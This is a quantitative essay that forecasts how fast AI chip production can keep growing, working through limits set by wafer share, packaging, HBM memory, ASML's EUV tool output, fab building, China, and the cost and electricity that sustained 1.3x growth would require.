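Nesov distrusted labelling gains as one-time, because Moore's law, the long-run trend in chip improvement, is probably made up of many such gains, and different people notice different ones at different times. This is a good objection to writing off improvements in technology, since a new one may replace each that runs out. It is a much weaker objection to treating a gain in market share as one-time, because AI's share of wafers can't exceed 100%.

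The best estimate of the current share comes from Venkat Somala, who reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in March 2026 that AI chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 12% of advanced logic output in 2025. Somala used sales and inventories to estimate how many chips the companies had made, then converted the chips into wafers using the size of each die and the proportion that worked. Epoch AI compared the result with a world supply of 3.2–3.5 million wafers, which it inferred from TSMC's revenue and estimated wafer prices. The estimate covers only the 3- to 5-nanometre manufacturing processes that current AI chips use.

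Not all of the other 88% is available to AI. Epoch AI warns in *AI Chip Components* that this remainder includes other companies' AI chips, such as Meta's and Microsoft's, as well as phone processors, unused capacity and errors in the estimates. Epoch AI describes the remainder as a rough guide, not a measure of idle lines.

Filling unused capacity could also raise output once, but by a factor of about 1.4 at most. Dean cited reports that TSMC's leading lines had sometimes run at only 70% of capacity. That spare capacity is probably gone, since Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC's 3-nanometre lines to run above their rated capacity in the second half of 2026. If so, AI chips can gain wafers only from new fabs or by taking them from other customers.

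### A worked example

Dean forecast that AI's use of wafers would grow 1.65× a year through 2027, and he estimated TSMC's expansion at 1.15× a year. If total leading-edge capacity grows at TSMC's rate, AI's share of it rises by a factor of 1.65 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 1.43 each year.

| Year | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of leading-edge wafers | 12% | 17% | 25% | 35% | 51% | 73% | 100% |

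In general, the time until AI reaches the largest share it can take is

**T = ln(M ÷ s) ÷ ln(g ÷ c)**

where s is the starting share, M the maximum share, g the yearly growth multiplier of AI's wafer use and c that of capacity. With these numbers, T is 5.9 years. Over that time AI chip output rises about 19-fold. Of this, a factor of 8.3 comes from the larger share and only 2.3 from new capacity, so on a logarithmic scale about 72% of the growth can't happen again. After 2031, output can grow only as fast as capacity, at 1.15× a year.

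Actual growth would slow more gradually than this, because AI companies would have to pay more and more to displace the remaining customers. The date is also sensitive to some of the assumptions.

| Change from the example | Years to the limit | Date | Growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 | 2031 | 1.15× |
| AI can take at most 60% of wafers | 4.5 | 2030 | 1.15× |
| AI already used 20% in 2025 | 4.5 | 2030 | 1.15× |
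| AI's wafer use grows 1.85× a year | 4.5 | 2030 | 1.15× |
| Capacity grows 1.3× a year | 8.9 | 2034 | 1.3× |
| Capacity grows 1.5× a year | 22 | 2047 | 1.5× |
| AI's wafer use grows only 1.3× a year | 17 | 2042 | 1.15× |

Changing the starting share and the ceiling moves the date by little more than a year. The growth rate of capacity matters far more, and recent growth has been well above 1.15×. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 2.5 million advanced wafers worldwide in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, an increase of about 1.5×. This explains why AI's share, by Epoch AI's estimate, was about 11% in both years. AI's use of wafers must therefore have grown roughly 1.5× too, slower than the 1.85× estimated for chip output. But a change of one percentage point in the share would close much of the gap, so the two estimates don't clearly conflict.

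Extending the 1.5× to 2035 would be a mistake. Output of 3-nanometre wafers grew about 1.8×, as TSMC was still increasing production on a new process, and some of the remaining growth may have come from refilling idle lines. Epoch AI also divides revenue by a fixed price for each process, so any rise in prices would be counted as extra wafers. Its 3-nanometre counts for 2025 are 4–13% higher than SemiAnalysis's, depending on the quarter.

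Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI's share is now rising faster than in the example. All the main AI chip families are moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will use just under 60% of that process's output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. If 3-nanometre wafers remain about 37% of all advanced wafers, as in 2025, AI's use of the process would equal about 22% of the total in 2026 and 32% in 2027, compared with 17% and 25% in the example. Chiam and colleagues include the processors and networking chips in AI servers, which Epoch AI leaves out, but the calculation omits AI chips made on the 5-nanometre lines, where TSMC still makes Blackwell. If AI's share is 32% in 2027, the growth rates in the example would exhaust the reserve in 2030.

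AI chip production can grow by taking wafers from phones, but only until those wafers run out. TSMC gives AI customers priority because their larger, more complex chips bring in more money and these customers provide most of its growth. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of the phone industry's 3-nanometre wafers to AI in 2026 would yield about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs, if memory and packaging were available for them. At that ratio, moving all 437,000 wafers would yield about 2.8 million GPUs and leave no more phone wafers to move.

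### Packaging and memory catching up

Packaging and memory, the tighter limits in 2025, are examples of catch-up growth. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI relies on industry reports of the company's year-end CoWoS capacity.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth in the year (midpoints) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6× |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9× |
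| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | 1.4× |

Packaging capacity was able to more than double in 2024 because it started small. Once there is enough packaging for every AI chip the fabs can make, there is no reason to expand it faster than wafer supply. Chiam and colleagues write that TSMC now plans its packaging around the shortage of 3-nanometre wafers, and that chip designers can also turn to outside packaging firms and to Intel. Packaging therefore no longer limits the growth of AI chip production, and its own growth now depends on wafer supply.

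Memory makers have a reserve similar to the one in logic wafers. HBM is made of DRAM, the ordinary memory in phones and computers, and manufacturers can convert DRAM lines to make more HBM. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM accounts for about 9% of DRAM demand in 2026, measured in bits. A bit of HBM needs three to four times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary memory, so HBM probably takes about a quarter of all DRAM wafers. Converting every remaining line would raise HBM output only about fourfold. If HBM's use of wafers grew 1.65× a year and DRAM capacity grew 1.15×, this reserve would also be gone by about 2030.

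In practice, memory makers will probably stop well short of that. The shortage has raised profit margins on ordinary memory to about HBM's level or higher, which removes the main reason to convert more lines. AI companies would have to pay more for each further conversion.

### Chip designers' margins

Nvidia charges far more for a chip than it costs to make, so a fall in its margins would let a given budget buy more compute. romeo first suggested that this might explain why the two forecasts differed. Nesov answered with an upper bound on the effect. An H100 cost about $49,000 in total, made up of about $34,000 for the server, $10,000 for networking and $5,000 for land, buildings, cooling and power. Even if 90% of the server's price were margin, removing it would cut the total by about 62%, and a dollar would buy 2.6 times as much compute. Ordinary improvement of 1.4× a year would achieve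 the same gain in about 2.8 years, so removing the margin would shorten Nesov's 22.5-year wait by that much.

Nesov added that if margins fell quickly, the gain would come before 2030 and make the later slowdown look even sharper. Another commenter expected most of Nvidia's margin to disappear by 2030, cutting the cost of Nvidia-based data centres by 30–60%.

The true gain is probably smaller than the upper bound. Nesov later put Nvidia's margin at only about 25% of the cost of a data centre, and removing all of it would save less than a year. romeo instead expected a gradual fourfold gain in silicon per dollar by 2045, and counted it towards the 1.4× trend in price-performance. Without that gain, the remaining estimates of 1.25× for efficiency and 1.05× for cheaper manufacturing multiply to about 1.3×. So even the rate that Nesov expected to continue after the spending boom may include a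 one-time gain.

Lower margins also can't raise chip output when fabs are already full, even though they let buyers with fixed budgets order more chips. While wafers are scarce, sellers have little reason to cut prices. Chiam and colleagues found that the price of renting even the old Hopper GPUs was still rising in March 2026. The gain from lower margins is more likely to come after the shortage ends, possibly in the 2030s, when it would partly hide a fall in spending.

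### The reserve left in 2035

A forecaster who expects 1.3× growth after 2035 needs to know how much of the wafer reserve will remain by then. If AI's share in 2035 is s and rises to 100% by 2045, average growth in chip output over the decade is

**c × (1 ÷ s)^(1/10)**

If leading-edge capacity grows 1.15× a year and AI uses all of it by 2045, an AI share of 50% in 2035 gives average growth of 1.23× a year over the decade, and a share of 75% gives 1.18×. Averaging 1.3× would require a 2035 share of about 30% or less, which the 2026 estimates have AI passing around 2027. Sustaining 1.3× from 2035 to 2045 would therefore require leading-edge capacity to grow at least 1.2× a year, or 1.3× if AI already uses all of it in 2035.

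The most likely cause of such a low AI share in 2035 is the crash that Nesov predicted for the early 2030s. A crash would return wafers to phones and computers and leave fab lines idle, and AI companies could then draw on that capacity a second time.

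## How fast fabrication capacity can grow

Whether leading-edge capacity can grow 1.2× a year or more after 2035 depends largely on how many EUV tools ASML can make. A chipmaker can build a fab in two or three years but must then fill it with these tools. ASML shipped 44 of its standard EUV tools in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). The number of EUV tools in the world's fabs limits advanced chip production and changes slowly enough to forecast.

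### A ceiling of about 200 gigawatts a year

A wafer goes through an EUV tool once for each of its finest layers. A 3-nanometre wafer has about 70 lithography layers, and about 20 of them need EUV. Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, used this to estimate how many tools a gigawatt of AI chips requires. Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, gave the figures for Nvidia's Rubin chips in an interview in March 2026:

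- The 3-nanometre logic takes 55,000 wafers × 20 exposures = 1.1 million exposures.
- Another 6,000 wafers of 5-nanometre logic and 170,000 wafers of memory bring the total to about 2 million.
- One tool exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it makes 75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 590,000 exposures a year.
- 2 million ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4, which Patel rounds to 3.5 tools per gigawatt a year.

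Memory accounts for about 40% of these exposures. Each memory wafer needs only four or five exposures, but a gigawatt takes three times as many memory wafers as 3-nanometre wafers.

Patel put the number of EUV tools already in fabs at 250 to 300 and expected ASML to add 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to about 100 in 2030. That makes about 700 tools by the end of the decade, enough for

**700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 gigawatts a year**

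if every tool worked only on AI chips. Phones, computers and ordinary servers need EUV too, so actual AI output would be lower. The 75 gigawatts in this reference's worked examples would occupy three-eighths of a fleet of 700. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter.

Patel's numbers fit the present reasonably well. A fleet of 275 EUV tools could support about 79 gigawatts a year, and Patel expected the United States to add about 20 gigawatts of capacity in 2026. AI would then use about a quarter of the world's EUV capacity, close to its estimated 17–22% share of advanced logic wafers that year.

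The least certain input is the 75 wafers an hour. ASML rates its current model at 230, and if the whole fleet ran at that speed, a gigawatt would need only 1.1 tools and the ceiling would be above 600 gigawatts. Fabs don't get near the rated speed, partly because many of their tools are older and partly because difficult layers need a longer exposure than the rating assumes. Even so, the ceiling could be wrong by a large factor. Such an error would change how many gigawatts the fleet allows but not how fast that limit rises each year, and the rate of increase matters more for the 1.3× question.

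### Extending the estimate past 2035

The fleet of tools changes in a simple way:

**tools next year = tools this year − retirements + new tools**

If each lithography tool prints the same amount of silicon every year, the limit on chip output grows at the same rate as the number of tools in use. ASML could therefore sell a record number of tools every year while percentage growth in chip output slowed, because each year's sales would add to a larger number of existing tools.

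Suppose ASML makes 100 tools a year after 2030 and nobody retires any. The fleet reaches 1,200 by the end of 2035, and the next 100 tools add about 8%. By the end of 2045 the fleet is 2,200, and another 100 add less than 5%.

For growth to last, tool production itself has to grow. If production starts at N₀ tools a year and is multiplied by g each year, the fleet after t years is

S(t) = S₀ + N₀ × g × (gᵗ − 1) ÷ (g − 1)

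where S₀ is the starting fleet. The starting fleet and the −1 matter less each year, so the fleet ends up multiplying by g as well. Chip output therefore settles at the growth rate of tool production, whatever rate it started from.

The table starts from 700 tools and production of 100 a year in 2030.

| Growth in tool production after 2030 | New tools in 2045 | Fleet at end of 2035 | Fleet at end of 2045 | Average fleet growth, 2035–2045 |
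|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,200 | 2,200 | 1.06× a year |
| 1.1× a year | about 420 | about 1,370 | about 4,200 | 1.12× a year |
| 1.2× a year | about 1,540 | about 1,590 | about 9,300 | 1.19× a year |
| 1.3× a year | about 5,100 | about 1,880 | about 22,400 | 1.28× a year |

Sustaining 1.3× annual growth in fabrication capacity would require ASML, alone or with a future competitor, to make about 5,100 tools in 2045, more than 50 times the 2030 figure. Starting later would require a larger initial jump. If production stayed at 100 tools a year until 2035, growing capacity 1.3× in 2036 would take 360 tools.

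Retirements lower these rates a little. ASML began large-scale EUV production around 2020, so few tools will wear out before the late 2030s. If a tool lasts 20 years and production stays at 100 a year, the fleet levels off at 100 × 20 = 2,000 tools, and average annual growth from 2035 to 2045 falls from 1.06× to about 1.05×.

AI can also take a larger share of the tools, but like its growing share of wafers, this is a one-time gain. Growth of 1.2× a year from 75 gigawatts in 2031 leads to about 460 gigawatts in 2041, which would need about 1,600 tools. That is nearly all of the roughly 1,700 tools that would be in the fleet by then if tool production stayed constant. Growth of 1.3× a year leads to about 1,030 gigawatts, which would need about 3,600 tools, or about 95% of the fleet even if tool production grew 1.2× a year from 2030.

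### How much faster tools help

ASML keeps improving its tools, so each one prints more wafers. Its next standard model, due in early 2027, is rated at 260 wafers an hour, 13% more than the current model. Tom's Hardware calculates that each new tool could make 21,600 more exposures a month without taking up more space in the clean room, the filtered area where chips are made. ASML also sells upgrades that speed up tools already in fabs, so older tools lower the average speed less.

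Over a longer period, Patel estimates that the capabilities of EUV tools have more than doubled, while their price has risen from $150 million to a projected $400 million in 2028. A doubling between 2020 and 2028 is about 1.09× a year. But some of that gain is better accuracy, which doesn't raise the number of wafers a tool can process, and newer manufacturing processes need more exposures per wafer. An allowance of 1.05× a year for the whole fleet seems reasonable, and 1.09× seems generous.

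| Fleet speed improves by | Average growth in output, 2035–2045, with 100 new tools a year | New tools needed in 2045 for a lasting 1.3× |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.06× a year | about 5,100 |
| 1.05× a year | 1.12× a year | about 2,500 |
| 1.09× a year | 1.16× a year | about 1,400 |

Faster tools add a lot to output growth when the fleet is barely growing, but they aren't enough on their own to sustain 1.3× growth a year. Even with the generous figure for tool speed, ASML would have to raise production to 14 times its 2030 level. If the fleet gets 1.05× faster each year and tool production grows 1.1× a year, output grows about 1.17× a year from 2035 to 2045.

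### ASML's plans since March 2026

ASML has raised its plans since Patel's interview. In July, ASML (2026) said it would increase its 2026 capacity of about 65 low-NA EUV tools by 30% in 2027, and that it was investigating another 30% for 2028. Low-NA tools are the standard type of EUV tool. NA stands for numerical aperture, a property of the optics that determines how fine a pattern they can print. The 30% refers to the number of EUV tools ASML can build in a year, not to its revenue or the world's chip capacity. ASML also gave a separate 30% figure for immersion tools, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and print coarser patterns, and expected to make about 130 of them in 2026.

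By October, ASML was telling investors that its planned output in 2027 and 2028, even with the 2028 increase, would not fully meet demand, and some customers already wanted to order for 2029 and 2030. Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026) reported that the company was considering about a dozen more tools in 2028.

| Year | New EUV tools, Patel | New EUV tools, ASML's plans |
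|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 70 | about 65 |
| 2027 | 80 | about 85 |
| 2028 | – | about 110, perhaps 120 |
| 2030 | about 100 | – |

ASML would pass Patel's 2030 figure two years early. If it then stayed at 110 tools a year, the fleet would reach about 755 tools by the end of 2030, or about 860 if production kept growing 30% a year. Those fleets would allow 215 to 250 gigawatts a year, compared with Patel's 200. Flat production would hardly change growth after 2035, because adding 110 tools to a fleet of 1,300 would still expand it by about 8%.

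A lasting 1.3× would require ASML to keep up its 30% growth rate for another 17 years, and its plan for the first two years suggests that it can't simply repeat them. The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that ASML is cutting the time to build and test a tool from 22 weeks to 15 or 16. The same floor space can then produce about 1.4 times as many tools, which covers most of the planned 1.7-fold rise between 2026 and 2028. According to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the company aims to meet demand without new clean rooms. Shortening the build time this way is a one-time gain, although ASML may find further savings.

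Larger increases need new buildings. ASML has started work on a campus near Eindhoven. It first expected to open the campus around 2030 or later, then signalled 2028, and now expects to finish the first phase in 2029. Tom's Hardware's *ASML accelerates 50-football-fields-size mega expansion plans in the Netherlands* (2025) described a plan for 20,000 additional employees and at least 357,000 square metres, on a site where the electricity grid is already strained and nitrogen rules complicate building. The first output will come about five years after the first public plans, so ASML will have to decide in the early 2030s on any expansion meant to produce tools in the second half of that decade.

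ASML's record on such plans is mixed. Evertiq's *ASLM plans to adjust capacity to meet future demand* reported in November 2022 that ASML aimed for capacity of 90 EUV tools a year by 2025–2026. It shipped 44 in 2025 and will make about 65 in 2026. Bits&Chips' *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* describes the expansion as one ASML could activate when needed, so demand explains at least part of the gap. The jump from 44 to 65 tools may therefore have drawn on preparations made years earlier, in which case it is another gain ASML can't repeat quickly.

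ASML's 2022 plan also included 20 High-NA tools a year by 2027–2028. These are a more expensive type that prints finer patterns, and ASML doesn't include them in its totals of 65, 85 and 110. Twenty a year would add less than a fifth to its planned 2028 output. Intel and Samsung plan to use High-NA tools in production from 2028, and TSMC by 2030–2031.

### Why suppliers expand slowly

EUV tools are very hard to make. Inside each one, a laser hits each droplet of molten tin three times to make it give off ultraviolet light. About 18 mirrors, made mainly by the German company Zeiss, direct the light onto the wafer. The wafer and the mask that holds the pattern move in opposite directions at about nine times the acceleration of gravity, and successive layers must line up to within about three nanometres. ASML assembles the tool in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and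 reassembles it there, which takes many months.

Patel thinks the suppliers of these parts will hold ASML back. Zeiss probably has fewer than 1,000 highly specialised people working on the mirrors, and ASML's supply chain includes more than 10,000 companies. Patel also thinks these suppliers underestimate how much demand is coming. AI developers order what they need, Nvidia plans for a little less, and each company further down the chain lowers the forecast again.

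ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors in October 2026 that the company's supply chain, including Zeiss, was not the limiting factor. Fouquet had a reason to reassure them, but he could be right and optics could still limit later growth. Zeiss may well be able to supply mirrors for 110 tools in 2028 and still need many years to supply several hundred.

Fear of overcapacity is probably the longer-lasting obstacle. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how customers placed duplicate orders after the pandemic to be sure of getting chips. Manufacturers expanded to match, but actual demand turned out to be much lower. Earlier gluts had already cut the number of significant memory makers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even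 though ChatGPT had started the AI boom by then. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, has said he is "very nervous" about whether AI demand will last.

Toolmakers are even more exposed to a slowdown than chipmakers, because their sales depend on how fast chip capacity is growing. If chipmakers have 700 EUV tools, they need 210 more to expand capacity 1.3× in a year, but only 70 more to expand it 1.1×. A slowdown from 1.3× to 1.1× would therefore cut tool orders by two-thirds while chip output was still rising, and a toolmaker that had built factories for 210 tools a year would have most of that capacity idle.

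Some investors would rather ASML's capacity stayed tight. Nick Rossolillo, whose firm owns ASML shares, told NDTV Profit's *ASML Bottleneck* that "staying capacity constrained protects the business" against weak orders around 2028–2029, when customers will have finished several new plants. ASML has started shifting some of this risk to customers by asking for large down payments, which also discourage duplicate orders.

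The case for faster expansion is that chip buyers could pay much more for the tools. By Patel's figures, a gigawatt of AI data centre costs about $50 billion and depends on about $1.2 billion of EUV tools, which last for many years. Buyers could pay several times as much for the tools without changing the cost of the data centre much. ASML has agreed higher prices with its main customers, and expects the full effect from 2028. Money can't do much about a shortage of trained people and finished factories over five years, but it can over 15. Patel's ceiling is therefore much stronger evidence about capacity in 2030 than in 2045.

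### The shortage of skilled people

Negele and colleagues doubted that the industry would reach a cumulative 10^36 operations by 2034 because of a shortage of skilled people, though they judged a significant expansion of manufacturing plausible. The roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 could perform about 10^30 operations in a year at full rated speed. If the stock grew 2.5× a year through 2034, the cumulative total by then would be about 6 × 10^33, less than 1% of 10^36. Reaching 10^36 would require the stock to grow about 4.5× a year for nine years. Their judgment is therefore evidence against an explosive buildout before 2034, and is consistent with chip output growing either 1.1× or 1.3× a year afterwards.

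The staffing problem matters more than the threshold in the later period. In a workforce that grows 1.3× a year, about 23% of the staff have less than a year's experience in the job and more than half have less than three, even if nobody leaves. This is a serious problem in work that takes years to learn. If Zeiss has close to 1,000 people making mirrors for 65 tools a year, making them for 5,100 tools with the same labour per tool would take almost 80,000.

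ASML's shorter build times suggest that labour per tool will fall, and high pay would draw engineers from other industries. Robots that could do this work would remove the labour limit. Without them, growing the specialised workforce by 10–15% a year for two decades looks much easier than growing it by 30%.

### Fabs and memory

Fab plans imply similar growth rates. SEMI (2025), the chip industry's trade association, forecast that capacity for processes of 7 nanometres and below would rise from 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 1.4 million in 2028. That is growth of about 1.14× a year, almost the same as Dean's estimate of 1.15× for TSMC's leading lines. SEMI made the forecast in June 2025, before chipmakers raised their spending plans for 2026, so capacity in 2028 will probably be higher than it forecast.

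A newer forecast of equipment spending suggests that capacity growth could go higher. Evertiq's *300mm fab equipment spending set to reach $227 billion by 2029* (2026) reports SEMI's forecast that spending on equipment for fabs that use 300-millimetre wafers, the standard size for advanced chips, will jump 31% to $149 billion in 2026 and then grow about 1.15× a year to $227 billion in 2029. The rule for EUV tools applies here too, because equipment is a flow and fab capacity is a stock. If spending kept growing at that rate, capacity growth would settle at about the same rate, or lower if each wafer of capacity became more expensive. In SEMI's 2025 forecast, spending on advanced equipment grew 1.18× a year to produce 1.14× growth in capacity.

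Few published figures reach past 2030. *89 fabs by 2030, 50 more by 2035* (Han, 2026) reports that SEMI counts about 89 fabs that companies are planning or building for 2026–2030 and expects them to plan another 50 for 2030–2035. The drop gives no support to the idea that fab building will keep accelerating, but it doesn't prove that construction will slow, since companies rarely announce fabs so far ahead and new ones are often larger. 3DTested's *Jensen Huang warns TSMC needs to 'work very hard'* reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said his company's demand alone could make TSMC more than double its capacity over the next decade. A doubling in ten years is growth of only about 1.07× a year.

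CNAS reports that customers have booked TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity through 2028, as well as all the output of a fourth Arizona fab on which construction had not begun. TSMC needs two to four years to build a fab, and sometimes longer.

Memory may be a tighter limit than logic. At Patel's 170,000 memory wafers per gigawatt, producing 200 gigawatts of AI compute a year would take 34 million memory wafers, or about 2.8 million a month. SEMI (2026) expects the world's 300-millimetre memory fabs to have capacity for 4.2 million wafers a month in 2027, including lines that make flash storage rather than the DRAM that AI chips need. The DRAM lines alone probably could not supply 200 gigawatts, even if they made memory only for AI.

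Memory capacity is also growing slowly. SEMI forecasts that wafer capacity will grow only about 2% from 2026 to 2027, although spending on memory equipment rises 29% in 2026 and 11% in 2027. Much of that money goes to converting lines to newer, more complex memory, which yields better chips but few extra wafers. CNAS notes that the yearly gains in bits per wafer have stalled over the past decade. Each new generation of AI chips also carries more memory. SK Hynix chief executive Kwak Noh-jung has said that the memory shortage could last until 2030.

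AI chips could use ordinary DRAM, which needs far less wafer capacity per bit than HBM, but processors would then spend most of their time waiting for data. A stack of the newest HBM moves about 2.5 terabytes a second through a strip about 13 millimetres wide along the edge of a chip, while ordinary DRAM in the same space moves 0.06 to 0.13 terabytes a second. Patel thinks customers would rather pay for fast models than wait for slow ones, but that preference reflects current prices. If HBM became much scarcer, developers could run overnight jobs on cheaper, slower chips.

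Packaging is less of a worry over a decade because the process is simpler and plants take less time to build. Shortages can still limit chip production in a single year. CNAS cites reports that a shortage of CoWoS packaging capacity led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from 4 million to 3 million.

### Older fabs, new entrants and China

Chipmakers could avoid the EUV limit by returning to older processes. A fab can make 7-nanometre chips without EUV by exposing the same layer several times with DUV tools, as Chinese manufacturers do. Dwarkesh Patel, interviewing Dylan Patel, suggested that existing 7-nanometre lines might add 50 or 100 gigawatts. Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip from 2020, performs about 310 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with a little over 1,000 trillion for the newer B100. Part of that threefold gain came from design improvements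 that engineers could reproduce on an old process.

Dylan Patel expected the real gap to be much wider. Large models run on many chips, and data moves far more slowly between chips than within one, so splitting a model across many weaker chips wastes much of their speed. Nvidia's Blackwell runs some large models about 20 times as fast as Hopper, though its rated speed is only two or three times as high. This example is weaker evidence than it looks, because both chips use the same generation of process. The gain came from design and networking, and some of it would carry over to 7-nanometre chips. Patel accepted that older fabs might come back into use if compute became valuable enough.

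AI companies can use this reserve only once, whatever its size. With 100 new EUV tools a year, the ceiling in 2045 would be about 630 gigawatts. Another 100 gigawatts from older fabs would raise it by 16%, adding about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth if spread over ten years.

New companies building fabs don't raise the limit either, as long as they buy from ASML. The most ambitious is Terafab, which Elon Musk is building in Texas to supply SpaceX and Tesla. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, told reporters in July that the planned expansion already took Terafab's needs into account, according to Euronext. The 85 and 110 therefore include Terafab's tools.

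Musk has talked about making a million wafers a month, which no company does on any single process today. At 20 EUV exposures per wafer, that would take about 400 EUV tools. This is more than the world's fabs had in early 2026, and nearly four years of ASML's output at the rate planned for 2028. A new customer of that size could still raise growth by giving ASML and its suppliers another reason to expand.

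China could add lithography tools that don't come from ASML. Export controls prevent its chipmakers from buying EUV tools, and its 7-nanometre production so far depends on ASML's DUV tools. Patel is confident that China will make its own DUV tools by 2030, perhaps on the order of 100 a year, though he calls this estimate a shot in the dark. He expects it to have working EUV tools by then but not to mass-produce them. ASML took five to seven years to go from working laboratory EUV tools to mass production, and a similar delay would put large-scale Chinese production at about 2035–2037.

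That timing makes China more important for the years after 2035 than for any forecast to 2030. If ASML stays at 100 tools a year and Chinese production rises steadily from zero in 2035 to 100 a year in 2045, the world's fleet would reach about 2,750 tools instead of 2,200, and would grow by an average of 1.09× a year instead of 1.06×. A much faster Chinese buildout is possible, since the government has treated chipmaking as a strategic priority and has more engineers to assign to it. To lift the world's fleet growth to 1.3× a year while ASML stayed at 100 tools, Chinese factories would have to make more than 3,500 EUV tools in 2045.

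## How much money and electricity continued growth would need

Even if toolmakers expanded fast enough for chip output to grow 1.3× a year, companies would still have to pay for the chips and power them. At Patel's figure of $50 billion a gigawatt for chips and their data centres, the 75 gigawatts of new chips in the 2031 example would cost $3.75 trillion.

### The cost of 1.3× growth

Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, which is about $110 trillion a year. The table is based on world economic growth of 3% a year after inflation and a constant cost of $50 billion per gigawatt.

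| Year | New AI chips at 1.3× growth | Cost | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 75 GW | $3.75 trillion | 2.9% |
| 2035 | 214 GW | $10.7 trillion | 7.5% |
| 2041 | 1,030 GW | $52 trillion | 30% |
| 2045 | 2,950 GW | $148 trillion | 77% |

If today's growth rates continued, spending on AI data centres in 2045 would exceed the value of everything the world produces today. The world spends roughly a quarter of its output on all investment, including houses, roads and factories, and AI data centres alone would need more than that by 2041.

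Patel's gigawatt figures include only the power that the servers draw, while the worked examples include power for the whole data centre. Cooling and electrical losses add 20–30% to the servers' power, so each bill in the examples could be about a fifth lower. That would delay the same problem by about a year.

The share of world output that goes to AI chips and data centres changes by a simple rule:

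**share next year = share this year × g × k ÷ y**

If chip output grows 30% a year and the world economy grows 3%, spending on new AI compute stays a constant share of the economy only if the cost per gigawatt falls 21% a year, to about $1.9 billion in 2045. If the cost doesn't fall, the economy has to grow 30% a year to keep that share constant.

Investors might accept spending that takes a rising share of world output for a while. In the next table, spending can reach 5% of world output in 2045, more than five times today's share and about a fifth of all investment.

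| Growth in chip output | New chips in 2045 | Share of world output at $50 billion per GW | Cost per GW that fits within 5% | Yearly fall in cost needed from 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× a year | 285 GW | 7% | $34 billion | 3% |
| 1.15× a year | 530 GW | 14% | $18 billion | 7% |
| 1.2× a year | 960 GW | 25% | $10 billion | 11% |
| 1.3× a year | 2,950 GW | 77% | $3.3 billion | 18% |

The cost per gigawatt has been falling much more slowly than the price of compute. A dollar buys 1.39–1.49× as much compute each year, but a watt also delivers 1.34–1.4× as much, so the cost per gigawatt falls by only 0–10% a year. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, a Dwarkesh Podcast essay by Dean and the podcast's host, extended current trends and found that $2 trillion would buy about 66 gigawatts in 2030. That is about $30 billion a gigawatt, which implies a fall of 7–10% a year from 2025.

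If the cost has already fallen to $30 billion by 2031, it would have to keep falling by about 8% a year for 1.2× growth to fit within 5% of world output, which is within the range of recent trends. Growth of 1.3× would still require the cost to fall by about 15% a year. Even if spending rose to 10% of world output and the cost fell 10% a year from $50 billion, the economy would have to grow about 7% a year to support 1.3× growth, more than twice its usual rate. Lower margins for Nvidia could reduce the cost once, by roughly as much as one year of the required fall.

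Growth of 1.3× is harder still because much of a data centre's cost isn't chips. Chips are 60–70% of the total, so even if they were free, everything else would cost $15–20 billion a gigawatt. Owners can spread some of this over several generations of chips by putting new ones into old buildings, but a growing fleet also needs new sites. Patel put the cost of gas generation at $1,500 to $3,500 a kilowatt, or $1.5–3.5 billion a gigawatt. At 1.3× growth, the power plant alone could use up the whole $3.3 billion allowance for 2045.

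### Electricity

The world uses roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of about 3,400 gigawatts. On the 1.3× path, the chips made in 2035 would draw 214 gigawatts if they ran all the time, about 6% of that average. They would use almost 1,900 terawatt-hours a year, nearly twice the recent annual growth in world electricity use of around 1,000 terawatt-hours.

The table compares each growth rate with today's consumption. The last column assumes that chips stay in service for five years.

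| Growth in chip output | Power for chips made in 2045 | Power for all AI chips in service in 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1× a year | 8% of today's world consumption | 35% |
| 1.15× a year | 15% | 60% |
| 1.2× a year | 28% | 100% |
| 1.3× a year | 86% | 270% |

On the 1.3× path, about a quarter of the chips made in 2045 would replace old ones and could take over their power supply. The rest would need new generation, built in a single year, equal to more than 60% of today's world electricity consumption. The whole fleet would draw about 9,350 gigawatts. That is nearly three-fifths of the world's use of all energy, including fuel for transport and heating, which Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, puts at about 5 × 10^20 joules a year.

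No physical law rules out continued growth. *GATE* bases its limit on computing on how much heat the Earth can shed, and allows computers to use 1% of the energy the planet radiates, or about 100 times the world's current energy use. The difficulty is building the electricity supply quickly enough and paying for it.

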